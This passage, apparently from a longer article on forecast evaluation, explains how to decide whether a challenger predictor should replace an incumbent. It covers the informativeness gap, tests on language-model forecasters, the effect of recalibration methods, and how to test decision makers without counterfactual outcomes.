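| Profit at a price of 80 cents | 40 cents | 30 cents |

A trader who follows the first predictor would never sell at 20 cents, and one who follows the second would never buy at 80 cents, so each predictor's information is useless at that price. A hospital that wants to avoid unnecessary tests on healthy patients would prefer the second predictor, and one that wants to operate only on patients who are almost certainly ill would prefer the first.

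### The informativeness gap

Blackwell's order covers only calibrated predictors, and it doesn't measure how much more useful one is than another. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, extend it in both respects. Their informativeness gap is predictor A's largest advantage in average payoff over predictor B across decision problems, for decision makers who take the forecasts at face value. To keep the gap finite, they consider only decisions in which the outcome changes each action's payoff by at most one dollar.

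They prove that the largest advantage always occurs in a decision with a single threshold. Their formula is therefore equivalent to a comparison of ticket profits. Let G(t) be a predictor's average profit from buying one ticket at price t when its forecast is above t and selling one when its forecast is below t. Then

gap(A, B) = max over t of [ G_A(t) − G_B(t) ]

Here a third party sets the price, unlike in a bet between the two predictors, where only the incumbent's price is available.

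In the running example, the incumbent forecasts 60%, the challenger forecasts 70% and the true frequency is 70%. At prices between 60 and 70 cents, the challenger buys and the incumbent sells. The challenger's advantage is largest just above 60 cents, where it gains 10 cents and the incumbent loses 10, a gap of 20 cents. The incumbent has no advantage at any price. If the true frequency is 64% instead, the challenger has an advantage of up to 8 cents at prices below 64 cents, and the incumbent has one of up to 12 cents at prices above 64 cents.

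A miscalibrated predictor can be better for every decision than a calibrated one. In an example from the paper, it rains on half of all days, and a calibrated predictor always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another predictor correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Those days make it slightly miscalibrated, but no decision maker would do better with the constant 50% forecast.

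Overconfidence is more serious. Suppose a predictor gives either 1% or 99%, each half the time, but is right on only 95% of days. At a price of 50 cents, following it earns 45 cents a day, while following a constant 50% forecast earns nothing. At a price just below 99 cents, following the predictor sometimes means buying a ticket worth only 95 cents, and the constant forecast earns four cents a day more. The predictor's expected Brier score is 0.049, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast, so it would pass almost any score gate, but it would fail a gate that allowed no loss in any decision.

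The gap depends only on forecasts and outcomes, so an evaluator can estimate it without access to the models. But small changes in forecasts can change it a lot. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if it rains is priced at 50 cents, and a predictor gives 50.1% whenever it is going to rain and 49.9% whenever it isn't. A trader who follows the predictor earns 50 cents a day. If the predictor swaps the two forecasts, the trader loses 50 cents a day, although each forecast has changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Feng, Qian and Tang prove that any measure of usefulness for decisions that avoids such jumps will miss some real differences or show false ones.

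### Tests on language models

Feng, Qian and Tang applied the measure to four widely used language models that forecast weather and Bitcoin prices. They first checked whether the models could be ranked, since each of two predictors can be much better than the other for some decisions. In most cases, one model was at least as good as the other for every decision, within a very small tolerance.

They then examined two pairs of models that ordinary measures had not separated. For one pair, the Brier score and the calibration error favoured different models, and for the other, both measures were nearly tied. The informativeness gap ranked both pairs more clearly because it is based on the decision where the two models differ most. A customer who faces other decisions may therefore see little difference.

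The researchers also tested six common methods for correcting a model's calibration after training. Several of them made the forecasts less useful for some decisions on a substantial fraction of the tasks, even when they reduced the calibration error. This can happen when a method merges forecasts that should stay separate. For example, suppose a model gives 40% to events that happen 20% of the time and, equally often, 60% to events that happen 80% of the time. Replacing both forecasts with 50% removes the calibration error. But if a contract that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 50 cents, someone who buys at the 60% forecasts and sells at the 40% forecasts earns an average of 30 cents per question. With the corrected forecasts, they have no reason to trade and earn nothing.

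Penalising the correction methods for lost usefulness reduced this harm, most clearly for temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's forecasts more or less extreme by a common factor. An organisation that recalibrates its incumbent should therefore test the recalibrated version as a new challenger before adopting it.

### The cost of requiring superiority everywhere

Requiring the challenger to be at least as good in every decision protects every user, but it heavily favours the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent always forecasts 60% and the challenger always forecasts 70%. The challenger passes only if the true frequency is at least 70%. If the true frequency is 69%, the challenger is off by only one percentage point, but it fails because someone who trades at 69.5 cents would do slightly better with the incumbent. In this example, the test gives the same result as adopting the challenger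 only if betting on the incumbent's forecasts at the challenger's prices can't make a profit.

A gate that covers every decision therefore needs a rule for unranked pairs. One option is to report no winner, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky allow in their 2017 comparison test. In practice, this means keeping the incumbent, because the organisation still needs a predictor in the meantime.

The test can also allow a small loss, such as one cent in any decision. Some tolerance is necessary because no amount of data can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. But the allowed losses can add up over many replacements, as in the simulations of diagnostic software, unless the gate also compares each challenger with every earlier version.

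The organisation could also use both predictors. In the example where one predictor identifies cases in which the event is certain and the other rules cases out, it could use the first for decisions with high thresholds and the second for decisions with low ones. For calibrated predictors, this achieves the same payoff as the join, which is Feng, Qian and Tang's term for the least informative predictor that dominates both. But the organisation would have to pay for two predictors, and different departments may act on different probabilities for the same event.

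An organisation that knows which decision thresholds it uses can compare the predictors at those thresholds alone. Many pairs that can't be ranked across all thresholds then have a clear winner.

### When only one action's outcome is visible

In the cases so far, an organisation could calculate what the challenger's advice would have earned, even if it didn't follow that advice. For example, people who see that it rained know what an umbrella would have been worth, whether or not they took one. Many decisions don't allow this calculation. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns how the other would have worked.

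An organisation that acts on its incumbent predictor may never collect the evidence that would justify replacing it. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent that acts on its current model and decides whether to switch to a rival by tracking the likelihood ratio between them. Suppose both models give an old treatment a 50% success rate, but the incumbent gives a new treatment 40% and the challenger gives it 60%. An agent that follows the incumbent always uses the old treatment. Since both models assign the same probabilities to the outcomes it sees, the likelihood ratio stays at one, even if the challenger is right.

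In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a decision maker, such as a government, that repeatedly chooses an action while an adviser, such as the opposition, recommends one. One of the two knows everything the other knows and has further information that would allow better decisions. An outside observer sees the action and the recommendation, but only the outcome of the action taken. Babichenko asks whether the observer can identify which of the two is better informed.

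If both agents choose the action they think best, the observer can't tell whether following the adviser would have been better. Babichenko therefore considers agents that know about the test and care only about winning it. Each round gets a score based on the two choices and the observed outcome, and the average score determines the winner.

If both agents choose at the same time, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed one in the long run, even if the available actions and their payoffs change from round to round. If one agent sees the other's choice before choosing, no such rule works in general. An exception is the decision to accept or reject a risky project, where the test can work if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision maker does. An organisation that wants to compare an incumbent with a challenger in this way should therefore collect both recommendations before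 either predictor sees the other's.

When there are two possible actions, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half of the payoff from the best decisions, even if the agents choose simultaneously. Choosing at random already achieves half. A decision maker trying to win the test can make choices that are bad for the organisation. When forecasts are compared using a proper score, by contrast, the forecaster usually does best by being honest.

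These limits apply to an observer who can't control the decisions. An organisation that can will often do better with a randomised trial. Suppose it follows the challenger's advice in a random tenth of cases, and the new treatment succeeds 60% of the time compared with 50% for the old one. After about 1,650 cases, including 165 given the new treatment, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% false positive rate. If the new treatment succeeded only 40% of the time, those 165 cases would include about 16 extra failures. A trial like this isn't possible for some decisions, such as whether to go to war.
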